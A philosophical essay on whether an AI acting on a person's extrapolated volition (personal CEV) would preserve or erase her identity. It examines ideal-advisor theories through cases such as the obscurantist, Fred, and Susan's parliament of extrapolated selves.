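*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a case that shows how an AI might use the idealised advisor more modestly. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Perhaps an idealised David would be a music fan and would want him to go. But if the actual David has no feeling for music, Zhuang argues, the fan's interests give him no reason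 to go and wouldn't make the festival good for him. That seems right, but an AI could also predict how the actual David would feel after ten minutes in the crowd. If he would cheer up, his own feelings, rather than the fan's interests, provide a good reason to tell him about the festival.

### Why should she listen?

The advisor may also lack authority over the person. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) argues that a fully informed self may care about things the actual person doesn't. Norlin (1995), in a review, explains why with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this feels to the friends, her advisor must empathise with them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not be moved by what an empathetic advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version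 of her who loves it wants her to.

According to Shemmer, Rosati imagines the actual person objecting that the informed one is "not really her". But Rosati doesn't think this settles the matter. The informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as she addresses the concerns that made us look for a better-informed view.

This standard helps with personal CEV because it lets an advisor's authority vary with the subject. The man with the glass of bleach wants a drink, and an advisor who knows what is in the glass addresses that concern. The obscurantist would presumably like to know whether her roof will last the winter, so her informed self has authority about the roof. But she never wanted a better-informed view of the subjects she refuses to learn about, so the advisor's views on those don't address her own concerns.

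Norlin points out that Rosati's argument applies to accounts in which the advisor knows everything. Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which the person knows all she is capable of knowing. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An AI could model the obscurantist in those conditions, without the forbidden books, and predict whether she would care what a much better-informed self wanted for her. Norlin calls this an empirical question, and an accurate model could answer it for one person at a time.

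Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor is possible. A person choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. But the obscurantist is very opinionated, so an advisor without a personality of her own would hardly be a version of that person.

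Rosati argued that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motivations. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivations from the start. This fits personal CEV well. Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody is already one of his desires, so an extrapolation that gives it weight adds nothing foreign. The same is true of the obscurantist's ideal of not knowing, but an extrapolation that starts from an ideal can still end without it.

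Rosati's other worry was that becoming fully informed might change a person's motivations so much that the informed self's judgements would have no authority for her. Beaulieu argues that the changes are beneficial. That would reassure most people, but whether the changes seem beneficial depends on who is judging. The informed self will approve of what made her informed, while the obscurantist thinks learning spoils people. An AI can't settle this dispute by assuming that the changes are beneficial.

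Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, takes nearly the opposite view to Rosati's. She argues that the advisor model depends so heavily on the actual agent's psychology that it can account only for reasons connected with that agent's motivation. This is plausible for an advisor who has just learned what is in a glass, but less so for one who has had fifty more years of growing up, because so much of her psychology may have developed in that time.

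### Correcting only the edges of a self

Noggle (1999) makes the best proposal for keeping an advisor close to the person, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. He first explains why philosophers keep idealising too far. If a man wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job, getting it doesn't help him, so we correct false beliefs. A lonely man may never have thought of getting a cat, though one would make him much happier, so we also supply missing information. Someone else won't want to go to the opera until he has heard some, and may need musical training before he enjoys it. Another person is too impatient to appreciate being a parent. Each correction seems reasonable after the last, until the advisor has to see life through every personality the person could develop.

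Noggle's possible selves include a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Each could be numerically the same person as Noggle, but neither would preserve what he calls integrity, the concerns and commitments that make him who he is. He sees no reason why the neo-Nazi's wishes should help determine his own good.

He suspects that the mistake comes from treating well-being like truth. Truth is the same for everyone, so it makes sense to look for it by removing everything peculiar to one point of view. But what makes someone well off can differ from person to person, so if we remove everything peculiar to a person while looking for her good, we also remove what made that good hers.

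Even without a hypothetical self, something has to determine which ways of satisfying a person's existing desires count. The lonely man wants company, and a cat would provide it whether or not he realises this, so it might seem simpler to appeal only to the desire he already has. Noggle replies that this only hides the idealisation, because the man doesn't yet want a cat. Appealing only to existing desires also allows absurd results. Someone who wants a minor political career could get one by converting to racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan.

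Noggle answers by picturing a person's beliefs and desires as a web. The convictions and projects around which she has organised the rest are near the centre, and passing whims and beliefs about particular things are further out. An advisor may correct the outer parts freely but should leave the centre largely intact. The corrections are then meant to bring her everyday desires into line with what she cares about most. This is why it serves Fred to be told where the diamond is.

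If personal CEV followed this rule, the AI could correct the obscurantist's mistaken beliefs about roofing without changing her refusal to learn, provided that the refusal really is central. Noggle's view also explains why she would dismiss an advisor who disagreed. Someone who holds a value thinks it worth holding, so she would expect an ideal judge to share hers and would conclude that a version of her who reads encyclopedias isn't perfect.

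However, under this rule, the more a person has built on a mistake, the less an AI could correct it. Noggle places some beliefs at the centre, including religious, political and even scientific convictions. The time cube man built his life around a false belief, so the rule would protect his error more than a casual mistake about cats. It would equally protect the nun's belief that God hears her, and the AI would have to act for her as though that belief were true.

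The rule also fits badly with the part of Yudkowsky's formula about being more the people we wished we were. Noggle thinks second-order desires usually express a person's central concerns, but that when the two conflict, the central concerns make her who she is. If Fred had organised his whole life around hating Steve and only occasionally wished to be free of hatred, an extrapolation that left out the hatred would fail to respect who he is.

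Noggle thinks people may sometimes change even their central commitments. He discusses Rosati's example of a man who has memorised Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and lives by her philosophy. Noggle calls him Randy. Randy is lonely because other people find him rude and dogmatic, and he badly wants friends. If he values friendship as deeply as he values Rand's philosophy, he may have to give up one of them. He can use his other central commitments to decide, as sailors might repair a ship at sea by standing on the planks they aren't replacing.

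Such a change would still be Randy's own, and an AI could predict it without consulting a monk or a neo-Nazi. But a long series of such changes could eventually replace all of Randy's original values. Armstrong's seven selves did something similar, each using the values that remained to revise the others. Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between the centre and the edge of a self. He also says that the closer a question comes to the centre, the more it is about what sort of person to be, rather than what would be good for this person. He would answer that question partly by appeal to moral ideals. An AI that did the same would be recommending a life to the person, and it should say so instead of calling the recommendation the person's volition.

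### An advisor who would rather be dead

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raised four objections to these theories. Three concern conflicts between informed selves and the difficulty of comparing lives. The fourth is that an idealised self, used to a far better existence, might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that the idealised self may see the actual person's life as we might see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The worry is that the idealised self has become biased, and is judging the actual life by how far it falls below its own. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't think advice to die must always be wrong, but they think the objection applies equally to personal CEV.

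A commenter on their article replied that the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the advisor's level, not to kill her. Whoever could build the advisor should also be able to raise her to that level. For most people this is a much better offer, but for the obscurantist it would mean doing to the woman herself what the AI had so far done only to the model.

In another comment, Yudkowsky answers that the advisor's despair may come from the psychology of loss. According to prospect theory, a description of how people make choices, we judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to our current situation, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. An advisor with this psychology would see the actual person's life as an enormous loss.

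Some invented numbers show how the bias could arise. Suppose a year of the actual person's life is worth 10, a year of the advisor's life 100, and a year of being dead 0. Judged as outcomes, living is better than being dead by 10. But the advisor starts from 100, so the actual life looks to her like a loss of 90, or −180 if losses count double. If she thinks of death as feeling nothing and leaves it at 0, death looks far better. It would look better even without the doubling, since −90 is also below 0. The bias comes from measuring the life, but not death, from the advisor's position. If she measured death from there as well, it would be a loss of 100, or −200 when doubled, and living would still look better.

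Yudkowsky would remove the advisor's starting point. He observes that experimenters can exploit judgements of gain and loss to make people's preferences go round in circles, so constructing a consistent volition requires converting those judgements into judgements about outcomes. The AI would then give the resulting volition an accurate model of the original person. The model would show that she experiences an improvement in her life as a joy, even if it would seem trivial to someone at 100, and the volition would have no reason to prefer her death.

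This deals with Sobel's case, but the result is even less like a person because it doesn't feel gains and losses. Yudkowsky also wanted it to have no conscious experiences, though he said he had no good idea how to achieve that. If its wishes belong to the actual woman, that can't be because it resembles her.

Yudkowsky suggests a better reason for thinking that they do. He doesn't want an AI to give him heroin just because an addicted version of him would think it a great idea. The volition should reflect how his current values judge a possible future, including the new desires he would have there, and shouldn't adopt those desires at full strength. On that approach, the obscurantist's present values decide how much her extrapolated self's delight in reading counts, and that delight is no more decisive than the addict's delight in heroin.

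Whether removing the psychology of loss takes the AI further from the person depends on whose losses it removes. The actual woman has never lived at 100, so the advisor's sense of having fallen from there isn't hers. The extrapolation created it, just as it created the decline that A+ feared in A's place, so removing it brings the advice closer to her.

But Yudkowsky's method would also convert the losses that a person does feel into outcomes. A retired pianist with arthritis may refuse to touch a piano because playing badly is worse to her than not playing. As an outcome, an hour of clumsy playing might be mildly pleasant. With an accurate model of her, the AI could predict that she might cry and allow for that, but it would then be treating her refusal as a feeling to manage, when she means it as a judgement about what is worth doing. The problem is more serious for someone who has decided,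 knowing fully what dementia is like, that she would rather die than live with it. An AI that converted her sense of loss into a list of outcomes might keep her alive for small pleasures, which she had asked it not to do.

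## Which of a person's possible extrapolated selves should speak for her?

A woman who decides at fifty that she would rather die than live with dementia may have thought otherwise at thirty, and may change her mind again at seventy. An AI that extrapolated her wishes from each of these ages could produce three informed selves who disagree about whether to keep her alive. All three would be extrapolated from the same woman, so each would have some claim to speak for her.

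### Too many voices

Sobel called the difficulty of choosing between a person's possible idealised selves the problem of "too many voices". Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates it with Susan, who is fifty. An AI could idealise Susan as she is now, as she was at twenty, or as she was at five. She may be best qualified to judge at the end of her life, when she has seen all of it, but the rest of her life could go in a vast number of ways, each leading to a different older Susan.

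Muehlhauser and Williamson think the objection is as serious for personal CEV as for ideal advisor theories, and they see a difficulty in each obvious reply. Picking one moment seems arbitrary. Combining the verdicts of several selves means weighing one self's preferences against another's, which raises the same problems as comparing the well-being of two people. And anyone who claims that all the selves would agree has to argue for it.

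Campbell does argue that a person's idealised selves would agree, but only about how satisfying each possible life would feel from the inside. Suppose several idealised selves could relive the same two lives as often as they liked. If one life felt better, they should all notice, just as people who had exactly the same experiences of strawberry and chocolate ice cream should agree about which was nicer. This is plausible, but only because Susan's values play no part in the ranking. Campbell says that any of us could rank the lives as well as she could, and that even a lab rat pressing levers might manage it. He also admits that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that her idealised self might not want it for her. Susan's selves can disagree again once the AI has to consider what she wants as well as what would feel best.

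The natural starting point for personal CEV is Susan as she is today, since she is the person the AI is supposed to help. But today may be unusual for her. If her brother died last week, an extrapolation that starts now may produce a different self from one that starts next spring.

Shemmer points out that a fixed starting date also doesn't guarantee a fixed answer. However much an informed self knows, it learns more by living another moment, which may change its preferences. If its advice to Susan changes too, there is no settled fact about what it wants for her. Shemmer thinks the advice can stay fixed only if it rests on preferences that the actual person has or should have, and on publicly available facts about how to satisfy them. That would keep the advice close to Susan but leave out most of what fifty years of growing up might teach her.

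### The order in which she learns things

Two extrapolations of Susan can start from the same day and add the same knowledge, yet produce different people. In 2008 Marcello, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, objected that the arguments someone comes to trust may depend on the order in which she hears them, or even on her mood at the time.

Suppose Susan is going to read two books, one arguing that she owes as much to strangers as to her family, and the other that loyalty to particular people is what makes a life worth living. Whichever she reads first will give her objections to the other. One extrapolated Susan gives her savings to famine relief and the other keeps them for her sister, though both know the same things. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders.

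The philosopher J. David Velleman, whom Campbell quotes, made a similar point about full information. Nobody can know everything, so an extrapolation would have to alter a person's psychology to let her hold all that knowledge, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick." Different alterations may produce different desires. Campbell adds that a theorist who picks one method risks choosing it arbitrarily or because he likes the result.

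A single experience might make as much difference as the order of the books. In one of Shemmer's examples, a gay liberal has an informed self who tries a heterosexual relationship and comes to find homosexuality disgusting. In another, a man who hates gay people has an informed self who spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, loses his hatred and wants to move to San Francisco. Shemmer is asking what these informed selves could justify to the actual men. But whoever designs an extrapolation has to decide which experiences to include, and different experiences might have given either man a different informed self.

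Some of Susan's extrapolated preferences don't depend on the order in which she reads her books. She won't want to drink bleach, for example. Yudkowsky's proposal also already allows for spread by having the AI keep options open. In a comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he says there can't be too many voices, and the only limit is how many the available hardware can model.

Having the AI act only where a person's extrapolated selves agree is a good answer for someone worried about her identity. Suppose Susan has prayed at dawn since she was a girl, and some of her extrapolated selves still pray while others have stopped. The AI would leave her free to keep praying. But the rule has two weaknesses. If her selves diverge quickly enough, the AI may find very little to do for her. It also can't always wait for them to agree. If Susan is unconscious and her doctors need to know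 whether to keep her on a ventilator, doing nothing is also a decision, and one of her selves may object to it.

### One self who lives every life

An AI might imagine one self who knows all of Susan's possible lives and can compare them, instead of choosing among many selves. Rosati describes full-information theories as attempts to lift us into an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective", from which one life would look best, or several would be tied for best.

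Sobel doubted that anyone could reach this position. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, he argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave her unable to experience another without bias. In Campbell's example, President Kennedy's assassination happens in every one of someone's possible lives, and she remembers each life while living the next. The news would shock her only once, so she would never find out what the other lives were like for the person living them.

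Sobel thought the most plausible way around this was what he called amnesia. The idealised Susan lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on, until all the memories come back at the end. Campbell compares it to a series of dreams, each of which seems real until the dreamer wakes and remembers it.

Sobel then objected that remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Susan might live one life happily in a valley she never leaves, and another as a diplomat who travels the world. When her memories of both lives return, the valley may seem cramped compared with the places she has since seen in memory, although it never seemed so while she lived there. Her judgement of that life is therefore unreliable.

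He also suspected that the process might drive Susan insane. Stipulating that she stays sane might not solve this. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that anyone similar enough to Susan to judge what is good for her might go mad, in which case the stipulation would leave no suitable judge.

Campbell thinks Sobel and Rosati ask too much of a comparison. People know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream, even though they can't taste the two separately at the same moment. Likewise, on Campbell's view, someone could compare a sadist's delight in causing suffering with a philanthropist's delight in relieving it without fully appreciating both at once. This argument helps with comparing how lives feel, which is Campbell's subject. It helps less with the valley, where Susan has to decide whether a quiet life matters to her, and the answer may depend on which of her memories have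 shaped her most.

One commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article thought the basic mistake was to imagine the advisor as a human being who could lose her mind. A computer model needn't have that weakness. But Susan's weaknesses may help shape what she values. Sobel, as quoted by Murphy, says that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Susan may treasure weekends with her sister partly because there won't be many more of them. An advisor who has lived a thousand lives, some with that sister and some without her, might not understand why those weekends matter so much to Susan.

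### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a model that doesn't require amnesia. They adapt it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament of delegates representing the theories. In their version, the AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths of development. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on choices and make trades.

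No delegate in the parliament has to live more than one life, and the delegates reach a single decision by voting and trading. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had decided. That is enough if personal CEV is an estimate of a person's values.

Trading matters because a simple majority vote takes no account of how much each delegate cares. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to help Susan keep up her dawn prayers, and whether to help her move abroad. Her parliament has three members. Near Susan is the present woman with a few mistakes corrected. Young Susan grew out of the woman she was at twenty. Far Susan has spent many imaginary decades studying. With some invented numbers, the possible results are worth this much to each of them:

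| What passes | Near Susan | Young Susan | Far Susan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prayers only | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| Move only | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Both proposals | +9 | +2 | −3 |

If the delegates vote on each proposal separately, both fail by two votes to one. The prayers are lost even though Near Susan cares about them far more than the others mind them. But Near Susan can offer to vote for the move if Young Susan votes for the prayers, and both proposals then pass. Near Susan ends up with +9 and Young Susan with +2, so both do better than without the deal.

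Near Susan and Young Susan each only had to weigh her own gain against her own loss, so nobody had to compare their feelings to reach this result. The deal would still go through if all of Near Susan's numbers were a thousand times larger. This partly answers a commenter who asked why a parliament should be acceptable for comparing values within one person when people don't accept it as a final solution for comparing values between persons. But it also means that the result depends on what each delegate has to offer, not just on how much she cares.

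For example, suppose Young Susan rated the prayers at −4 instead of −1. She would then lose 4 from the deal and gain only 3, so she would refuse it. Near Susan has nothing else to offer, so the prayers would be lost even though she still values them at +10.

The deal is also unstable with the original numbers. Far Susan loses 3 from it, so she has a reason to offer to vote for the move herself if Young Susan votes against the prayers. Young Susan would then get +3 instead of +2, Far Susan would lose 2 instead of 3, and the prayers would fail. But Near Susan and Far Susan would both prefer neither proposal to the move alone, so they could defeat it together, returning all three to where they began. The parliament's preferences are circular, like those of Arbital's pizza eater, even though each delegate's own preferences are consistent. Whether Susan keeps her prayers may depend on when the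 bargaining stops, or on a rule that the first deal is binding.

A lottery could instead give each proposal a chance of passing equal to its share of the votes. Near Susan's single vote would give the prayers a one-in-three chance without any bargaining, but that is a weak safeguard for a lifelong religious practice.

Trading works best for someone with one overriding commitment. A delegate who shared the obscurantist's refusal to learn, and cared little about anything else, could protect that refusal by conceding on her house, her diet and her holidays. A woman with ten distinctive loyalties is worse off, because she may have to give up nine of them to keep the tenth. If she holds them as ideals in Buss's sense, she may think it a betrayal to trade them at all.

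### Who gets a seat?

The parliament partly protects identity because it lets less altered selves vote, whereas a single distant advisor could overrule them. It could also have included both the young Russian nobleman and the landowner he became, so neither would have depended entirely on his wife's promise.

But an earlier self is not always closer to the present person. Suppose Susan belonged to a strict sect at twenty, left it at thirty, and is prouder of leaving than of anything else. A delegate extrapolated from her twenty-year-old self may still want her to return. Giving that delegate a seat protects who Susan used to be, but may harm who she is now. Near Susan deserves her seat because she differs so little from the actual Susan, not because she comes from an earlier time.

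The method of choosing delegates could also leave selves like her with almost no votes. Suppose every extrapolation passes ten forks, with two branches at each. That gives one Susan at the start, 1,024 at the end, and 2,047 versions across all eleven stages. Only 15 of them have passed three forks or fewer. If the AI filled the seats at random from all the versions, these 15 would get about 0.7% of the seats. If it gave each stage an equal number of seats, they would get 36%. A programmer could defend either method, and the choice might affect Susan's prayers more than anything the delegates said to each other.

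Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that the AI might have to choose delegates carefully, because if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". To exclude damaged versions, someone has to decide what counts as damage. A Susan extrapolated from the year after her child died might be too unhappy to judge anything, or she might understand something that the others don't. A designer who thinks religion is a delusion could treat the wish to pray at dawn as a symptom, and so remove the delegates who would have defended it. The psychological studies of the "true self" give some reason to fear this, since people tend to see the changes they approve of as authentic.

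Another commenter suggested avoiding mad parliaments by setting the standards in advance. The person might decide how much weight to give to long life, happiness, having children and influence on the world. The AI would score her simulated lives by those weights, and she would choose one she found acceptable from the top ten. Someone replied that a person who could already write down such a formula wouldn't need her volition extrapolated. The formula would also commit her to her present standards, including any that rest on a mistake.

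Even with sensible appointments, no delegate would have the experience to compare her life with all the others. She may therefore overvalue or undervalue something in her own life. Young Susan's −1 for the prayers could be such a mistake if she gave up praying at twenty-one and has forgotten what it was like. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this problem might defeat a definition of a person's good, but not necessarily an estimate of it, if the delegates know enough between them. They also concede that delegates used to a much better existence might still judge the actual person better off dead.

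The last difficulty they raise is that if the model needs fairly accurate simulations of the delegates, the simulated people might matter morally. A commenter quoted Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which some predictions require simulating individuals in such detail that they count as living beings, and most civilisations are uncomfortable about switching them off afterwards. If a parliament used a hundred detailed simulations of Susan, each might be a person, and most would no longer be needed after the vote.

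Yudkowsky wants the AI's model of possible lives to be abstract so that the AI doesn't create people while deciding what to do. But an abstract model has to leave things out. It would probably keep Susan's fear of pain and her love for her family, since nearly everyone has those, and it might easily miss whatever gets her out of bed to pray.

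## Can the person's own wishes about the extrapolation protect her?

If Susan could tell the AI that her dawn prayers must count, she wouldn't need delegates to bargain over them. Yudkowsky's formula seems to let her do this, because the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" counts only the desires that a person would want counted. On this reading, if an AI extrapolates someone in a way she objects to, the result is not her CEV.

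No other clause in the formula promises a person as much protection.

### What Fred would want left out

Yudkowsky's main example of someone disowning a desire is Fred, who wants to murder Steve. In the simplest version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to kill Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve for him would not be helping him. (Yudkowsky adds that he wouldn't kill Steve in any case. He only wants to know whether it would count as helping Fred.)

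In the harder version, Fred has decided on the murder, and the AI leaves it out of his volition because he hopes to be free of the hatred behind it. To reach that result, the AI checks where the desire came from and predicts that the hope will grow stronger over the years. It then reduces the hatred in its model of Fred and finds that he would then reject the murder.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm give three more examples of people who want different desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony is a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. Ryan's case is the most encouraging for someone worried about her identity, because counting his wish would restore part of who he used to be.

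Fred wants to lose his hatred, but the obscurantist needs the clause to preserve an attitude that the rest of the formula may remove. The wording allows for this. She would want the extrapolation to include her refusal to learn and leave out the contents of the forbidden books.

But it is unclear which version of her should answer. The choice hardly matters for Fred, because both he and the man he hopes to become think that hatred is no reason to kill. The obscurantist, however, would give one answer today and might give the opposite answer after reading the books.

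Even today's answer may be hard to find. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the face they had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring it. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had chosen looked solemn. An AI therefore can't just take the obscurantist's word for what she wants included. It has to look at the rest of her mind, as it did with Fred. That is reasonable, but it lets designers who dislike ignorance dismiss her refusal as a rationalisation.

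### Does the obscurantist have a CEV at all?

A commenter under *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* used this clause, together with the one about being more the people we wished we were, to reject the whole example. The commenter wrote that CEV against the obscurantist's desires is a contradiction in terms. Someone's desires can be extrapolated in infinitely many ways, and some of the others may be sensible, but they shouldn't be called CEV. The commenter concluded that someone who wants all his desires left as they are has no personal CEV.

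If this is right, personal CEV can't erase the obscurantist, because it doesn't apply to her. But a wish for her desires not to change doesn't rule out the calculation, because an AI can work out what she would want after reading the books without changing what she actually wants. To block it, she must want the AI not to act on desires that she would have only after learning more.

She also doesn't refuse all knowledge. She would probably be glad if someone noticed her roof was rotten. More accurately, she has a volition about roofs and may not have one about the subjects she refuses to study. Even someone who refused every kind of extrapolation would still have her actual decisions, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero" on his scale of distance.

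The poster agreed that extrapolating the obscurantist against her wishes would be a contradiction, but replied that extrapolating her in accordance with her wishes might be one too. The poster compared the formula to the logical statement

*p* and not-*p* and *q*,

where *q* says that every part of the statement is true. Here *p* stands for "if we knew more", and the other two parts stand for what follows from the remaining clauses. The AI has to suppose that the obscurantist knows more. Her wishes imply that it must suppose she doesn't. And the formula requires the AI to satisfy all its clauses at once, which is impossible.

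The analogy depends on reading the clauses more strictly than necessary. Suppose a man's will says that his children should share everything he owns equally, and later says that his daughter Anna should have the house. His executors give Anna the house and divide the rest, rather than declare the will contradictory. An AI could similarly suppose that the obscurantist knows more, except where she would not want the added knowledge to count. The clauses contradict each other only if the AI's designers insist that "knew more" has no exceptions.

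Some exceptions would be hard to apply, though. Suppose she tells the AI to leave out any fact that would make her cruel. To find out which facts those are, it would have to extrapolate how she would change if she learned each one, then ignore the extrapolations in which she became cruel. She might accept that, since the ignored extrapolations wouldn't affect what the AI does for her, but she might also think it had already done what she told it not to do.

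The poster's last complaint was that if some obscurantists have no personal CEV, a theory meant to satisfy people's desires fails to satisfy theirs. This is a serious objection to a theory of well-being, since things can go well or badly for an obscurantist. It is less serious for a method that an AI uses. Yudkowsky thinks an AI should never force a confident answer out of a procedure that doesn't work. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity "wants" in his sense, and he even considers that people might not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. In that case the attempt should fail early and do no harm. One person could object to being predicted for the same reason, and an AI could still bring her firewood when she asked for it.

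But extrapolation was supposed to improve on doing only what people ask. If the AI treats her as having no volition, it protects her convictions by no longer correcting her mistakes.

### The present self or the extrapolated self?

Suppose a man is about to drink from a glass that holds bleach. He prides himself on never checking his drinks, and he wants the AI to ignore anything he would learn by checking. If his present wish governs the extrapolation, his extrapolated volition is to drink the bleach.

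Yudkowsky rejects this result using the example of a genie. The genie tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop its "insolent backtalk", and the genie obeys. Yudkowsky doesn't think giving Fred such a genie would help him, and he sees little moral difference between murdering someone with a genie bottle and murdering them with a bullet.

Now suppose that the extrapolated self decides. The man no longer gets the bleach, because the version of him who knows what is in the glass sees no reason to ignore it. But the obscurantist loses her protection if the extrapolated woman, whom it was meant to guard against, no longer wants it.

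Yudkowsky's proposal tends to favour the extrapolated self over the present one. He says that if we would not, once extrapolated, want our volitions carried out, the system replaces itself with something else we want or shuts down. That helps the obscurantist only if her extrapolated self still objects. He also writes that the whim of the present moment counts for something, but that it may be outweighed by a future self who would predictably "shriek in horror".

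Elsewhere he gives both selves a say. He writes that the rules change if we scream, and that they change now if we would predictably scream later. This works well when only one self would scream, but here both might. The obscurantist is horrified at the thought of becoming a reader, and the reader may be horrified that anyone would have kept the books from her.

It is easy to mistake the extrapolated self's approval for the present self's. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people choose inconsistently because several systems in the brain value things, some by deliberating and others by repeating whatever worked before. Researchers might be able to extract a consistent set of preferences from the deliberative system. The reason to prefer this system is that it may be the only one we would endorse "if we better understood our own neurobiology". Mary would probably endorse her deliberative system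 today if it helped her refuse cake. But a nun may get up at night to pray partly out of habit, and she has never thought of the habit as separate from herself. In her case, the endorsement of the deliberative system comes from a version of her who has studied neuroscience.

Yudkowsky's case of the stubborn Fred suggests a way to limit which of a person's present wishes are protected from extrapolation. Fred refuses to consider box B, but he would be indignant to find box A empty. His volition is muddled because these attitudes conflict. The AI therefore has a reason to give his refusal less weight without relying on an extrapolated Fred who has different values.

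The same test would show that the man with the glass had made a muddled choice if he would be furious, as the bleach burned his throat, that nobody had stopped him. The AI could also predict how the obscurantist would react to the harm caused by her ignorance, without revealing what she had missed. Suppose one of her forbidden books explains how to treat her daughter's fever. Her refusal to read it is muddled if she would blame everyone around her for not telling her, but not if she would grieve and still think she had been right not to read it.

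This is a better test than asking which wish is more reasonable, because it uses her own reactions. However, calling a refusal muddled weakens it but doesn't settle what to do instead, so someone still has to decide whether Fred gets box B. The test also protects anyone who is stubborn enough, even a man who would die of bleach poisoning without regretting that he hadn't checked.

### Wiser by whose definition?

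We can't let the wiser self decide without first defining "wiser". Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a made-up word, "flongy". You can't ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would already need a definition to know what being flongier meant.

His solution is to begin with changes that don't mention wisdom. You can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. You can then make yourself wiser by that definition, ask for a new one, and repeat, keeping track of how far you have gone.

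This removes the circularity, but the starting point isn't neutral. In one forum discussion of CEV, someone said he would make people wiser by sending them to a website about rationality, and someone else pointed out that another person would send them to church. The obscurantist might say that a wise woman knows when to stop learning. If the AI starts from her definition, the next version of her still won't have read the books and will probably define wisdom in much the same way. If it starts by adding knowledge, the next version will have read them and may think the old definition was an excuse.

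Yudkowsky also requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection, which means roughly that the people it extrapolates would approve of extrapolating them that way. This doesn't settle the matter either:

| How the AI extrapolates her | Who results | Does she approve of the method? |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the forbidden books | A better-informed woman who still refuses to read them | Yes |
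| It includes them | A woman who is glad to have read them | Yes |

Both methods pass. Yudkowsky expected something like this for humanity. He thought different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standards, and he was content with any that would be a nice place to live. One person might be content with that too if she only wanted a pleasant life. But if she wants to know whether the AI will preserve her as an obscurantist, the answer depends on which endpoint it reaches.

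For some people, neither method would pass. A woman might become curious enough to want the books included if the AI left them out, but wish she had never read them if it put them in. She is like Yudkowsky's person who doesn't want a banana when she has one and complains when she has none. Her wishes about her own extrapolation are muddled, so the AI can't use them to choose a method.

The order of the changes also matters. Arbital's version of CEV gives people more knowledge, along with better self-control or the ability to modify themselves. If the obscurantist could modify herself before reading anything, she might remove her curiosity and make her refusal permanent, but if she read everything first, she might remove the refusal instead.

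### Choosing an advisor

One compromise is to let the AI correct the facts and let the present self choose a direction. A 2022 philosophical proposal called the trusteeship solution takes this approach, though it was meant for ordinary decisions, not AI. Its author agrees with critics of ideal advisor theories that a person has many possible ideal selves, and argues that none of them automatically has authority over her. She should therefore do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she could see them all.

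The author's example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and interesting experiences, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York, a green-tech investment banker in Brussels and a violent eco-terrorist. Each has full information and reasons without error. The actual Greenie decides which of them to trust. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, using her own judgement about what is good for Greenie rather than simply following Greenie's present preferences.

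This handles the bleach case. All of the man's ideal selves know what is in the glass, so if he wants to live, none of them will tell him to drink it. The approach also gives the obscurantist a say that she lacks when the extrapolated self decides, because a version of her who loves reading has no authority unless she grants it. She could instead choose one who has read the books and still thinks the real woman should never open them. An AI could predict her choice from descriptions that left out the books' contents.

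The drawback is that every candidate is fully informed. The obscurantist can't choose a trustee who shares her ignorance, so she may distrust them all. The time cube man is worse off, since no ideal version of him believes in the time cube. The author accepts that a few people might find all their ideal selves alien, but thinks such people are very rare and that a choice between disagreeable options is still better than no choice. That seems true, but those few are the people whose identities personal CEV is most likely to erase.

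The proposal also lets an uncorrected person make a very large decision. Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and suddenly realise that this is what she has been looking for all along. The author replies that the ideal selves have already removed the mistakes, so the remaining choice is hers. But knowing the facts doesn't make someone kind. If Fred chose while furious with Steve, he might pick the ideal self who was best at getting away with murder.

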